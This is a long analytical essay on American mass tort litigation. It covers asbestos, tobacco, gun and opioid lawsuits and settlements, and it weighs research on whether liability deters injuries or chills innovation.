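Early asbestos cases were risky for the lawyers. *Asbestos Litigation*, a report by the American research institute RAND, explains that each one needed scientific evidence about the disease and proof of which products the worker had breathed in. But lawyers could reuse evidence of what the manufacturers had known in later cases against them. By the mid-1980s, law firms were screening workers for signs of exposure, filing hundreds of claims together and negotiating over the whole group. Ten firms brought a quarter of the annual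 claims against major defendants in 1985 and three quarters in 1995.

These firms had solved the problem Galanter described, of one-shotters facing an experienced opponent. White found that after a jury awarded punitive damages against a company, its settlement costs rose sharply and thousands more people sued it. In one Mississippi trial, 12 plaintiffs chosen from a group of 1,738 won a total of $48 million, and some who had no detectable asbestos disease received $2 million or more. The judge told the parties to settle the other 1,726 claims or face the same jury again, and they settled.

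### Who paid, and who received the money

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, which under American law let it keep operating while it reorganised its debts. It eventually handed responsibility for its asbestos claims to a trust that paid victims from a limited fund. At least 73 asbestos defendants had gone bankrupt by mid-2004.

After each bankruptcy, the plaintiffs' lawyers looked for somebody else to sue. They eventually named at least 8,400 defendants, including the baby food company Gerber, which was sued because its factories had contained asbestos. RAND warns that this undermines deterrence, because executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think it has little to do with their liability.

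About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. RAND estimates that $21 billion went on the defence, $19 billion on the claimants' lawyers and other legal costs, and $30 billion, or 42%, to the claimants.

Many people who filed asbestos claims were not yet ill. In most states, a worker who learned of harmless scarring had to sue within a year or two or risk losing the right to sue at all, so people filed early to protect themselves. By the late 1990s, more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer. The trusts set up to pay asbestos claims often paid only a small fraction of a claim's value, even to people who were dying.

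### Did the lawsuits end the use of asbestos?

American asbestos consumption fell 97%, from 750,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 25,000 in 1994, without a general ban. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban in 1989, but a court overturned it two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type of asbestos in commercial use until 2024.

White thinks liability did more than regulation to reduce asbestos use. Workplace limits were weak in the 1970s, yet by the end of that decade producers had removed asbestos from many products. European countries also had heavy exposure and weak regulation, but far fewer lawsuits. In 1986, Britain had four times as many mesothelioma cases per person as the United States and a fifth as many legal claims. European consumption fell more slowly until governments introduced bans in the 1990s.

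The first federal workplace limits date from the same few years as *Borel*, and White accepts that this prevents firm conclusions about the early 1970s. Published research on the cancer risk would have put off some buyers anyway. Still, liability seems likely to have had a large effect. Most of that effect must have come from the fear of future claims, because the biggest wave of lawsuits arrived around 2000, when very little asbestos use was left to prevent.

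The litigation also failed to protect the people whose illnesses led to it, because they had already inhaled the asbestos fibres by the time they could sue.

### Do injuries rise when liability falls?

In both histories, several things changed at once. Economists try to get around this by finding a law that altered liability in some states and not in others, then comparing the two groups:

effect = (change in injuries where the law changed) − (change in injuries where it didn't)

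This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that injuries would have followed the same trend in both groups if the law had stayed the same.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied hospitals in five states. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what patients could win for non-economic losses such as pain. Under a cap, a careless hospital expects to pay for less of the harm it causes. Zabinski and Black compared rates of preventable adverse events, such as infections caught during treatment, with rates in control states. The rates rose after the caps, though according to Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, deaths did not.

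This is some of the best evidence that damages prevent injuries, but it comes from five states that acted at about the same time. Another change in those states might have contributed, or hospitals might have started recording injuries differently. The evidence also covers only a reduction in liability, and hospitals might not respond as much to an increase.

Other research on medicine has found less deterrence. Michelle Mello and colleagues found "little evidence" that greater malpractice risk made hospitals follow clinical standards more closely, according to a passage quoted by Overlawyered (2017), a blog critical of litigation. They did find some evidence of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records and health surveys going back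 to 1979 and estimated that liability had at most a modest effect. They saw signs of a larger response when states changed the standard of care that doctors had to meet. That fits Cooter's argument that where the law sets the limit may matter more than the size of the penalty.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A hospital might respond to lawsuits by preventing obvious mistakes without improving its routine care. The evidence on driving is mixed. According to Jotwell, a site where scholars review recent research, there have been nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers safer, and some of the more sophisticated ones found no effect.

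In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd examined deaths from accidents other than car crashes in American states between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that laws limiting liability had, on balance, prevented about 24,000 deaths, the opposite of what deterrence would predict. They argued that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them.

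The explanation is possible, but Rubin and Shepherd did not observe people buying these things. States also often passed several reforms together, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the reforms studied was associated with more deaths. A result this surprising needs direct evidence of the mechanism. Still, the result points to a real gap in the simple theory of deterrence, because liability can also make a useful product more expensive or drive it off the market.

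### When manufacturers leave

Childhood vaccines came close to that outcome. In the early 1980s, American parents began to sue over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

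Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Court ruled in *Bruesewitz* that they can't sue over the vaccine's design at all. Later research did not support the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so liability had threatened the supply of a valuable product over a harm it probably didn't cause. A newer version with fewer side effects replaced the original for American infants in the 1990s, after the scheme had removed most of the pressure from lawsuits.

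Makers of small aircraft also blamed lawsuits for their decline. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against a manufacturer once a small plane was 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production. Besides liability, competition from a large stock of used planes contributed to the decline.

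In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test how liability affects safety. They found that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing the limit. Pilots and owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer seemed to take more care. But a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study measures how liability affects a product's users. It can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had led manufacturers to design safer planes.

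Lawsuits over medical implants reached companies that had only supplied raw material. DuPont had sold small amounts of Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. Implants were a tiny market for chemical companies but carried a potentially huge liability, so several suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Using difference-in-differences, Galasso and Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* that the rise in suppliers' liability risk greatly reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials.

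Galasso and Luo's newer study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), follows leading medical device companies over time. After a lawsuit, the sued company introduced fewer new products, and so did other companies making the same kind of device. Galasso and Luo found no such decline for other kinds of device, and no slowdown in patenting.

A drop in new products could mean that patients lost good devices or that they avoided bad ones. A lawsuit may also follow news that a technology is failing, in which case companies might have held back even if nobody had sued.

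### The argument over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used similar evidence to argue that, for widely sold products, the benefits of product liability may well be smaller than its costs. Manufacturers already have reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators can require safety features. Many victims also have insurance that covers part of their losses, and lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate them. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. For asbestos, the amount was about $1.33 on RAND's figures. They also looked at research on aircraft, cars and vaccines and found no good evidence that liability had made them safer. They thought the case for liability was stronger for products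 that sell in small numbers, because reputation and regulation have less influence there.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had too much confidence in markets and regulators and had dismissed liability on thin evidence. They also rejected the idea that only safety and insurance matter, because product liability gives an injured person the power to hold the manufacturer responsible for a wrong, which an insurance payment doesn't do.

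The dispute over deterrence depends largely on how much buyers and regulators know. Liability may add little for small planes, because nearly everyone who gets into one knows that it can crash, and investigators study the wreckage when one does. With asbestos, producers hid the danger, regulators failed to act on what they knew, and victims fell ill decades later. A bad reputation could not protect people from a risk they had never heard of. Only lawsuits brought the producers' documents into the open.

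Polinsky and Shavell make a stronger case about cost than about safety. The studies they relied on are too few, and measure too many different things, to show that liability has no effect on safety. The later hospital results suggest that it has some effect, at least where the same defendant treats thousands of people a year and can change its procedures quickly.

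## 1954 to 2006: the tobacco lawsuits

Cigarettes, like asbestos, kill people decades after they first use them, and the manufacturers of both hid what they knew. But asbestos claims bankrupted Johns-Manville, while cigarette companies paid smokers nothing for forty years. In March 1954 Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) reports that smokers and their families brought hundreds more suits before the early 1990s, and that none succeeded. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) reported that the companies boasted they had never paid a penny to settle.

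### Why smokers lost

Unlike Galanter's car manufacturers, which settled the cases they might lose, the tobacco companies fought every case. R.J. Reynolds reasoned in a confidential 1980 memo that if the industry lost or settled a single case, thousands more people would file claims, and it could not afford even small payments to all of them.

Each plaintiff needed experts on cancer, epidemiology and advertising, and the companies made the rest of the case as expensive as they could. One industry lawyer, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the companies had won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. Company lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbours, former spouses and childhood friends under oath. They questioned Rose Cipollone, a smoker from New Jersey, for four days, and asked her whether she bit her fingernails. Another woman dropped her suits after days of questions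 about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide.

Cipollone sued in 1983 and died the next year. Her family won $400,000 after a four-month trial, lost it on appeal, and dropped the case in 1992, a few months before a second trial. By then their lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money, not counting their time. Judges routinely ordered plaintiffs' lawyers to keep the companies' documents secret, even from lawyers with similar cases. Unlike asbestos lawyers, who could reuse evidence from one case to the next, tobacco lawyers mostly had to start again, so they gained few of a repeat player's advantages.

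The companies also argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and jurors tended to agree. This argument was hard to reconcile with the industry's public position that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. The warnings printed on cigarette packets from 1966 strengthened the companies' argument about choice. In the Cipollone case, the Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 federal law preempted, or displaced, most state-law claims that the warnings were inadequate. Smokers could still sue for fraud, but to prove it they needed the companies' internal documents.

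### A plaintiff that had never smoked

Those documents began to leak in 1993. They showed that the companies had manipulated nicotine levels, suppressed research on health risks and aimed advertising at children.

Plaintiffs' lawyers now had money as well as evidence. In March 1994 about sixty firms, many rich from asbestos cases, contributed $100,000 each to a class action for addicted smokers across the country. An appeals court ruled in 1996 that the case could not proceed as a class action because state laws differed too much.

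A second approach worked better. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued for the money his state had spent treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Because the plaintiff was a state and not a smoker, the companies could not tell a jury that it had chosen the risk. They also could not wear it down or embarrass it. Moore hired private lawyers, who provided money and experience in return for a share of whatever they recovered. By the summer of 1997, most states had sued. State attorneys general, some of whom are now suing OpenAI, have used similar partnerships since.

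The libertarian Cato Institute objected that a company would owe nothing to a smoker but would owe the state for the same illness if the smoker was on Medicaid. It also complained that states could prove causation by statistics alone. Statistics are a reasonable way to show that cigarettes raise a state's medical bills, even if they can't show which patients would have stayed healthy. Whether the states lost money overall is less clear, since smokers pay cigarette taxes and die younger. Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Tobacco Deal*, found that the states that sued already taxed cigarettes at an average of 45 cents a pack, against 24 cents in the others. The companies settled before any jury decided whether the states had lost money.

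Before the tobacco companies settled, they had to hand over their files. The Minnesota case alone uncovered about 35 million pages, including documents the companies had withheld by misusing attorney-client privilege. Minnesota settled in May 1998, during closing arguments. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled, and the four states together were to receive about $40 billion.

### The 1998 settlement

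The companies had first tried for a single national deal. In June 1997 they agreed to pay $368.5 billion and accept federal regulation in return for protection from class actions. They would also have paid a penalty of up to $2 billion a year if teenage smoking did not fall far enough. The deal needed an act of Congress. Anti-smoking groups persuaded senators to toughen the bill, the companies ran advertisements calling it a huge tax increase, and the bill failed in June 1998.

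Five months later the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the remaining 46 states. It had no penalty for missing a target on teenage smoking. Its main terms were:

- The companies would pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years. The payments continue indefinitely after that, and they rise with inflation but fall when cigarette sales do, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*.
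- They would stop using billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoons and branded merchandise, and would sponsor no more than one sport each.
- They would close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had produced skewed science for them.
- They would put the documents from the lawsuits on public websites and pay about $1.5 billion for a foundation to campaign against smoking.

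The states gave up their own claims. Smokers kept theirs, as the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019) explains.

### Who paid the $206 billion

Most of the money was a charge on future sales rather than a penalty for past ones. Bulow and Klemperer expected this charge to level off at about 35 cents a pack. The companies paid only $2.4 billion in proportion to their market value.

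The difference matters because of how a company sets its price. Its profit is

profit = (p − c − s) × Q − L

where p is the price it receives per pack, c is the cost of making and selling a pack, s is the settlement charge per pack, Q is the number of packs it sells and L is a lump sum for the past. The company owes L whatever price it chooses, so L gives it no reason to change p. But it owes s on every extra pack, just as it would owe a tax, and its main competitors owe the same. They can all raise their prices together.

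Bulow and Klemperer's figures for 1997 allow a rough estimate of who would bear the charge. Americans bought about 24 billion packs at an average of $1.90, and the companies made about 33 cents of profit on each. A 35-cent charge would raise the price by 18%. Most research at the time found that a 10% price rise reduced sales by about 4%, so sales would fall by about 7%, or 1.8 billion packs. Each year the companies would lose around $0.6 billion in profit, and smokers would pay about an extra $7.7 billion on the packs they still bought.

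This estimate assumes that the companies raised prices by exactly the amount of the charge, but they seem to have raised them by more. *Puff the Magic Settlement*, published about a year later, reports that prices rose by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. Snyder (2007) reported Bulow's later estimate that the agreement had let the companies add about 20 cents a pack beyond all their new taxes and settlement costs. On 20 billion packs, that would bring in about $4 billion a year, far more than the lost sales cost them.

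The companies also agreed to pay the lawyers $750 million a year for five years and then $500 million a year indefinitely. Bulow and Klemperer argue that this explains why everyone called the companies' payments to the states damages. Private lawyers can claim a share of damages, but giving them a share of a new tax would be hard to justify. Governors and attorneys general could announce a victory over the tobacco industry without having voted to raise taxes on smokers.

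Their criticism fairly describes who paid, but it is a weaker argument that the states should have raised taxes openly, since Congress had just failed to pass a much larger increase. The states had less excuse for accepting the same charge on every cigarette, which meant that a company that made its cigarettes safer owed just as much per pack. Bulow and Klemperer would have preferred a tax on tar and nicotine, which would have given companies a reason to make less harmful cigarettes.

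### Protecting the companies from cheaper rivals

If a settlement makes only some companies raise their prices, smokers can switch to the others. Including the four earlier state deals, the settlement charge came to about 40 cents a pack, while a pack cost 20 cents to make. Companies outside the agreement could easily have undercut its members.

The agreement therefore rewarded small manufacturers for joining by charging them nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level. The states also agreed to pass laws requiring companies that stayed out to deposit a similar sum per pack in escrow, nominally to cover future legal claims. These deposits were not tax-deductible, so by Bulow and Klemperer's calculation, an outsider would have to raise its price by about 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit, which left it 20 cents worse off than a member.

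State legislators had little choice but to pass such a law. At a hearing in January 1999, North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, warned that without it the state's payments could fall to zero if the companies lost enough of the market (North Dakota Legislature, 1999). A state that disliked the settlement gained nothing by refusing to sign, because its smokers would pay the higher national price anyway. About 40 more companies eventually joined the settlement, according to the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*.

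Rivals accepted the same terms, but only because the states helped the largest companies keep their market. The states also acquired a financial stake in that market. When a North Dakota legislator asked what would happen if nearly everyone stopped smoking, Heitkamp confirmed that the payments would stop too. Washington State sold 29.2% of its future payments to its Tobacco Settlement Authority, which issued bonds against them, so the bondholders needed people to keep buying cigarettes. It is worth asking of any large settlement, including Meta's, whether the company is paying for its past conduct or for its future sales.

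### Did the marketing change?

Cigarette billboards disappeared, but they had never been a large part of the marketing budget. In 1996 outdoor and transit advertising and branded merchandise made up 17% of the $5.1 billion the industry spent. Payments to retailers, coupons and free gifts made up another 68%. These worked largely as price cuts, and the agreement mostly did not restrict them.

The companies gave up the rest with little resistance. On the first day of the 1997 talks, they offered to retire Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man. Bulow and Klemperer suggest that none of the companies stood to lose much if they all had to stop competing for new smokers, because they spent most of the profit from each new smoker on that competition.

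The tobacco companies' total marketing spending then rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to more than $15 billion in 2003, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and most of the 2003 total went to discounts. This looks like the substitution that Galanter's welfare lawyer warned about. The companies stopped the kinds of promotion that the agreement named and expanded others, and the discounts offset part of the price rise that was discouraging people from smoking. Engstrom and Rabin also cite evidence that manufacturers sometimes broke the limits on advertising to young people.

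### Would smoking have fallen anyway?

Teenage smoking fell quickly after the settlement. In the government's national school survey, the share of high school students who had smoked in the previous month dropped from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. But the 1997 figure was unusually high, after a rise earlier in the decade, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

Cigarette consumption per adult fell 44% between 1963 and 1997, and almost all of that decline came while the tobacco companies were still winning in court. Taxes, smoking bans, health warnings and news about cancer all contributed. Thirty-eight states raised their cigarette taxes substantially between 1988 and 1998, while smoking bans were spreading.

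The state settlements significantly reduced smoking, mostly by raising prices, according to a 2004 study by Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon that Engstrom and Rabin quote. Engstrom and Rabin say the agreement led the companies to raise prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000. That is nearly twice the roughly 60 cents that Bulow's figures imply, with about 40 cents for the settlement charge and 20 cents for the companies' extra margin. Snyder estimates that the agreement directly reduced smoking by about 4%, a reduction far too small to explain the fall in teenage smoking, even though young people respond more to price than adults do.

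Reducing a very large harm by a small percentage can still be worth a lot. Using data from Massachusetts, Cutler, Gruber and Hartman (2002) valued the longer lives that would result from the settlement at $65 billion through 2025, about ten times the value of the payments or any other effect. They add that the net gain depends on how much weight to give the pleasure that former smokers lose.

For the companies, the settlement was mainly a cost of continuing to sell cigarettes, and their customers paid most of it. It still prevented some deaths, because higher prices led people to smoke fewer cigarettes, which reduced the harm. This benefit required no change in the product, but it depended on customers paying by the pack and noticing the price.

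### Where the money went

The states had said they were suing over the medical costs of smoking, and many people expected them to spend the proceeds on preventing it, but the agreement did not require them to. Between the 2000 and 2019 fiscal years, they spent 2.6% of their tobacco revenue, including cigarette taxes and settlement payments, on programmes to prevent smoking or help people quit. New York spent $700,000 of settlement money on sprinklers for a public golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers.

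The states had a defence for spending the settlement money on other things, since they had paid smokers' medical bills with money that could have gone on parks and roads. But the settlement's promised public health benefits depended on spending to prevent smoking. The foundation, whose money the agreement reserved for that purpose, did run a national campaign. By its own estimate, its advertising kept more than 2.5 million young people from smoking between 2015 and 2018 alone.

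### Opening the files

The document archive may have had more effect than the payments, though it cost far less. It holds nearly 15 million documents, and more than a thousand scientific papers, news reports and other publications have drawn on it. Engstrom and Rabin call such litigation a catalyst because it draws attention to a problem, uncovers hidden information and makes it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry.

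The tobacco record gives them some support. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate cigarettes in 1996, it relied on tobacco companies' internal documents, many of them from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such power, but Congress granted it in 2009. Philip Morris was the second most admired company in America in a 1990 survey but had the worst reputation in a 1999 survey. It later renamed itself Altria.

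Engstrom and Rabin present the causal link as tentative, and public opinion was already turning against the industry. In 1980, long before the leaks, 58% of Americans viewed it unfavourably, rising to 75% by 1996. Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, had earlier placed litigation among the "somewhat less successful" ways of reducing smoking. Other companies may have learned to keep fewer records, as General Motors' list of forbidden words suggests.

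The documents helped later plaintiffs, but less than one might expect. In Florida, a jury's findings that smoking causes disease and that the companies had hidden this now apply in thousands of individual cases. By 2018 the companies had paid more than $800 million in judgments there. Outside that group, Philip Morris still won 44 of the 68 cases that reached a verdict between 1999 and 2019.

### The racketeering judgment

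The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written for organised crime. It sought to recover about $289 billion in medical spending. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only remedies directed at future conduct, so the government could no longer demand the companies' past profits.

After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She prohibited further false statements about health and banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", which suggested that some cigarettes were safer. She also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, its addictiveness and their manipulation of nicotine.

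The ban on "light" took effect in 2010, after the companies' appeals, and by then Congress had passed its own ban. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and kept the gold packs.

An appeals court upheld most of Kessler's judgment in 2009, but the companies continued to contest the wording of the corrective statements she had ordered. In 2015 they won the removal of a line saying that they had deliberately deceived the public. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than eleven years after her order. The companies and retailers kept disputing the signs she had wanted in shops, which did not go up until 2023.

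## 1998 to 2026: gun and opioid lawsuits

In autumn 1998, as the states were completing their deal with the tobacco companies, New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry. Congress eventually barred most such suits. About twenty years later, thousands of local governments sued the companies that made and sold prescription opioids, and those companies promised to pay more than $50 billion.

### Cities against gun makers

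Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors for public nuisance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The claim let Chicago seek its own extra costs for police, firefighters and public hospitals without having to prove each shooting victim's case. Chicago and the other cities that sued also wanted to reduce the flow of guns into illegal markets.

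The gun makers had a defence that the tobacco companies lacked, because the costs Chicago complained of came mostly from crimes by people the manufacturers had never dealt with. Cigarettes, by contrast, kill people who use them as intended.

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest gun maker, broke with other manufacturers and reached an agreement with the federal government and several cities and states. The federal housing department, HUD (2000), announced that the company would fit locks to all its guns and put "smart gun" technology, which lets only an authorised user fire, into newly designed handguns. Smith & Wesson also accepted restrictions on how dealers sold its guns, including at gun shows. The Clinton White House (2000) said the agreement was the first time a major gun maker had committed to fundamental changes in design, distribution and marketing.

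No other large manufacturer signed. Federal officials tried to make signing profitable by steering police purchases towards companies that accepted the terms, and the mayors of Detroit, Atlanta and Miami-Dade joined them. HUD said law enforcement agencies bought more than a quarter of all guns sold. But private customers reacted faster than police departments. The National Rifle Association's lobbyist called the deal a "futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and gun owners boycotted the company. The boycott almost bankrupted Smith & Wesson, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, published on a site critical of the industry. The company's British owner sold it in May 2001, and the Bush administration abandoned the agreement.

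Smith & Wesson may have given up less than either side suggested. Less than a month after the deal, the company published its own interpretation of the agreement, saying that it mostly put existing company practices in writing. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) therefore called the settlement a sham. Neither is a neutral source, since the Center wanted stricter gun control and Smith & Wesson had strong reason to play down its promises during a boycott. Still, the company lost customers over the deal, whether or not the terms would have made its guns safer. In the tobacco settlement, the states had protected the companies that signed from cheaper rivals, but Smith & Wesson had no such protection.

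### The shield and its exception

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) in 2005. It bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Supporters argued that a single successful lawsuit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. Congress left out an amendment that would have kept companies liable for gross negligence. Some members of Congress have since proposed a liability shield for AI developers.

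A recent study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. If that's right, the threat of lawsuits had been holding back the supply of handguns, even though the cities had won very little in court. It doesn't follow that the threat had made guns safer or kept them from criminals.

The Act's most important exception covers a company that knowingly breaks a state or federal law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation causes the injury. Federal appeals courts ruled that the general nuisance laws of New York and California were too broad to count as such laws. An Indiana court disagreed and let the city of Gary continue its nuisance suit, but in 2024 Indiana's legislature passed a law to end the suit.

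Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued on narrower grounds. They argued that the maker of the killer's rifle had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by advertising the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". Connecticut's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the law could apply to gun marketing and the families were suing over the company's own advertising as well as the killer's crime. The families settled for $73 million in 2022. The insurers of Remington, the main defendant, paid the settlement; Remington had gone bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020. The settlement could influence other gun makers, but it came too late to change how Remington advertised.

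States can also use the exception to allow lawsuits against the gun industry again, by passing laws that plainly apply to gun sales. New York passed one in 2021, and California and New Jersey followed. These laws require the industry to take reasonable precautions against illegal sales and misuse. A federal appeals court upheld New York's law in 2025.

One product has changed since then. Chicago and several states sued Glock because a small illegal switch can turn its pistols into machine guns. In October 2025, Glock announced that it would replace many of its models with a new series. California had just banned the sale of pistols that are this easy to convert, so the lawsuits were at most part of the reason.

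The Supreme Court first interpreted the exception in June 2025, in a case brought by Mexico. Mexico alleged that American manufacturers knew some of their dealers were supplying traffickers and did nothing to stop them. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The justices reasoned that a company helps a crime only if it takes part in it, and that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale the manufacturers had assisted. Mexico accused them of selling to rogue and honest dealers on the same terms, which the Court treated as indifference. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the exception survived. But a plaintiff who relies on aiding and abetting now needs evidence about specific sales, and usually can't get it until discovery, which comes after a motion to dismiss.

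### The opioid settlements

More than a million Americans have died of overdoses involving opioids since 1999. Misuse of prescription painkillers such as OxyContin drove the first wave of deaths, up to about 2010. Heroin and then illegally made fentanyl drove the later waves. From about 2017, states, counties and cities filed thousands of suits accusing manufacturers of prescription opioids of misleading marketing, and distributors and pharmacies of filling suspicious orders.

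Most of the local governments' cases went into an MDL before Dan Polster, a federal judge in Ohio. The table shows the largest national settlements that followed, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025) and the settlements' official website, National Opioid Settlements (2024).

| Companies | Payments | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora (distributors) | Up to $21 billion over 18 years | Pool data on shipments; detect suspicious orders; stop linking sales staff's pay to sales of controlled drugs |
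| Johnson & Johnson | Up to $5 billion over nine years | No selling, marketing or lobbying for opioids for ten years |
| Teva | Up to $4.25 billion over 13 years | Strict limits on promotion; no bonuses based on opioid sales |
| Allergan | Up to $2 billion over seven years | No making or selling of opioids until 2033 |
| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Up to about $13 billion over 6 to 15 years | Check prescriptions for warning signs; no penalties for pharmacists who miss sales targets |

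The tobacco settlement had let the states spend their money as they liked. The public plaintiffs in the opioid lawsuits had learned from this, and at least 85% of the opioid money going to states and local governments must pay for treatment, prevention and other responses to the crisis. This rule is harder to enforce because some states don't publish what they spend.

Unlike the tobacco payments, the opioid settlement payments don't depend on future sales. An opioid company can't pass them on to its customers as easily, but they give it no reason to sell fewer opioids. Any lasting effect on its behaviour must come from the conduct terms or the fear of more lawsuits.

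The most original of these terms is the distributors' shared data clearinghouse. A pharmacy that supplies the black market can split its orders among distributors so that none of them sees an alarming total. The clearinghouse combines the three companies' data and gives it to them and to state regulators. Each distributor must also limit a pharmacy's orders, based on the pharmacy's past orders and those of similar pharmacies nearby. Most of these terms last ten years, according to the *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022).

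The limits seem to have changed what pharmacies do, but not always for the better. Some pharmacies have reportedly become reluctant to order buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, because it is itself a controlled opioid.

### Had the companies already changed?

Opioid prescribing peaked in 2012, when pharmacies dispensed about 81 prescriptions for every 100 Americans, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rate had fallen to about 59 by 2017, when most of the lawsuits were just beginning, and to 43 by 2020. The first national settlements came in 2021, so they can't have caused any of the decline. New medical guidelines, state databases that track prescriptions, criminal cases against doctors and alarm about overdose deaths contributed.

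Several companies had also dropped the practices they later promised to avoid. Johnson & Johnson stopped marketing opioids in 2015 and stopped selling them in 2020, so the ten-year ban it later agreed to mostly prevents it from starting again. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, stopped promoting opioids to doctors in 2018.

The lawsuits may have contributed to these earlier decisions. A few local governments had sued before 2015, and Johnson & Johnson left the market after losing a trial in Oklahoma in 2019. But earlier penalties had done little to restrain Purdue. In 2007, an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and paid about $600 million. Purdue kept promoting the drug, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes committed over much of the decade after the 2007 plea.

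The clearinghouse is more plausibly a change in conduct, because the distributors had not pooled their data before. But by the time it was introduced, prescriptions were no longer the main danger. Deaths involving opioids rose by 67% between 2017 and 2023, mostly because of illegal fentanyl, which does not pass through licensed distributors.

### Courts divide over public nuisance

Many of the opioid suits relied on the same legal claim as the cities' gun suits, and the opioid companies agreed to pay before the courts had decided whether that claim was valid.

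In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for creating a public nuisance. The state's Supreme Court overturned the award in November 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and selling of a legal product, partly because a manufacturer can't control how people use the product after selling it. The judges feared that applying nuisance law could make companies liable for almost any product that causes social harm.

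Ohio's courts reached the same result for a different reason. A jury in the federal MDL found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable in 2021, and Judge Polster ordered them to pay two counties about $650 million. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims. By then the three chains had accepted national settlements worth about twenty times the Ohio award.

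Other courts have accepted the theory. In 2022 a federal judge found that Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling prescriptions without proper checks, and the company later settled for $230 million. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a nuisance case that a West Virginia city and county had brought against the three distributors, after a trial judge had rejected it.

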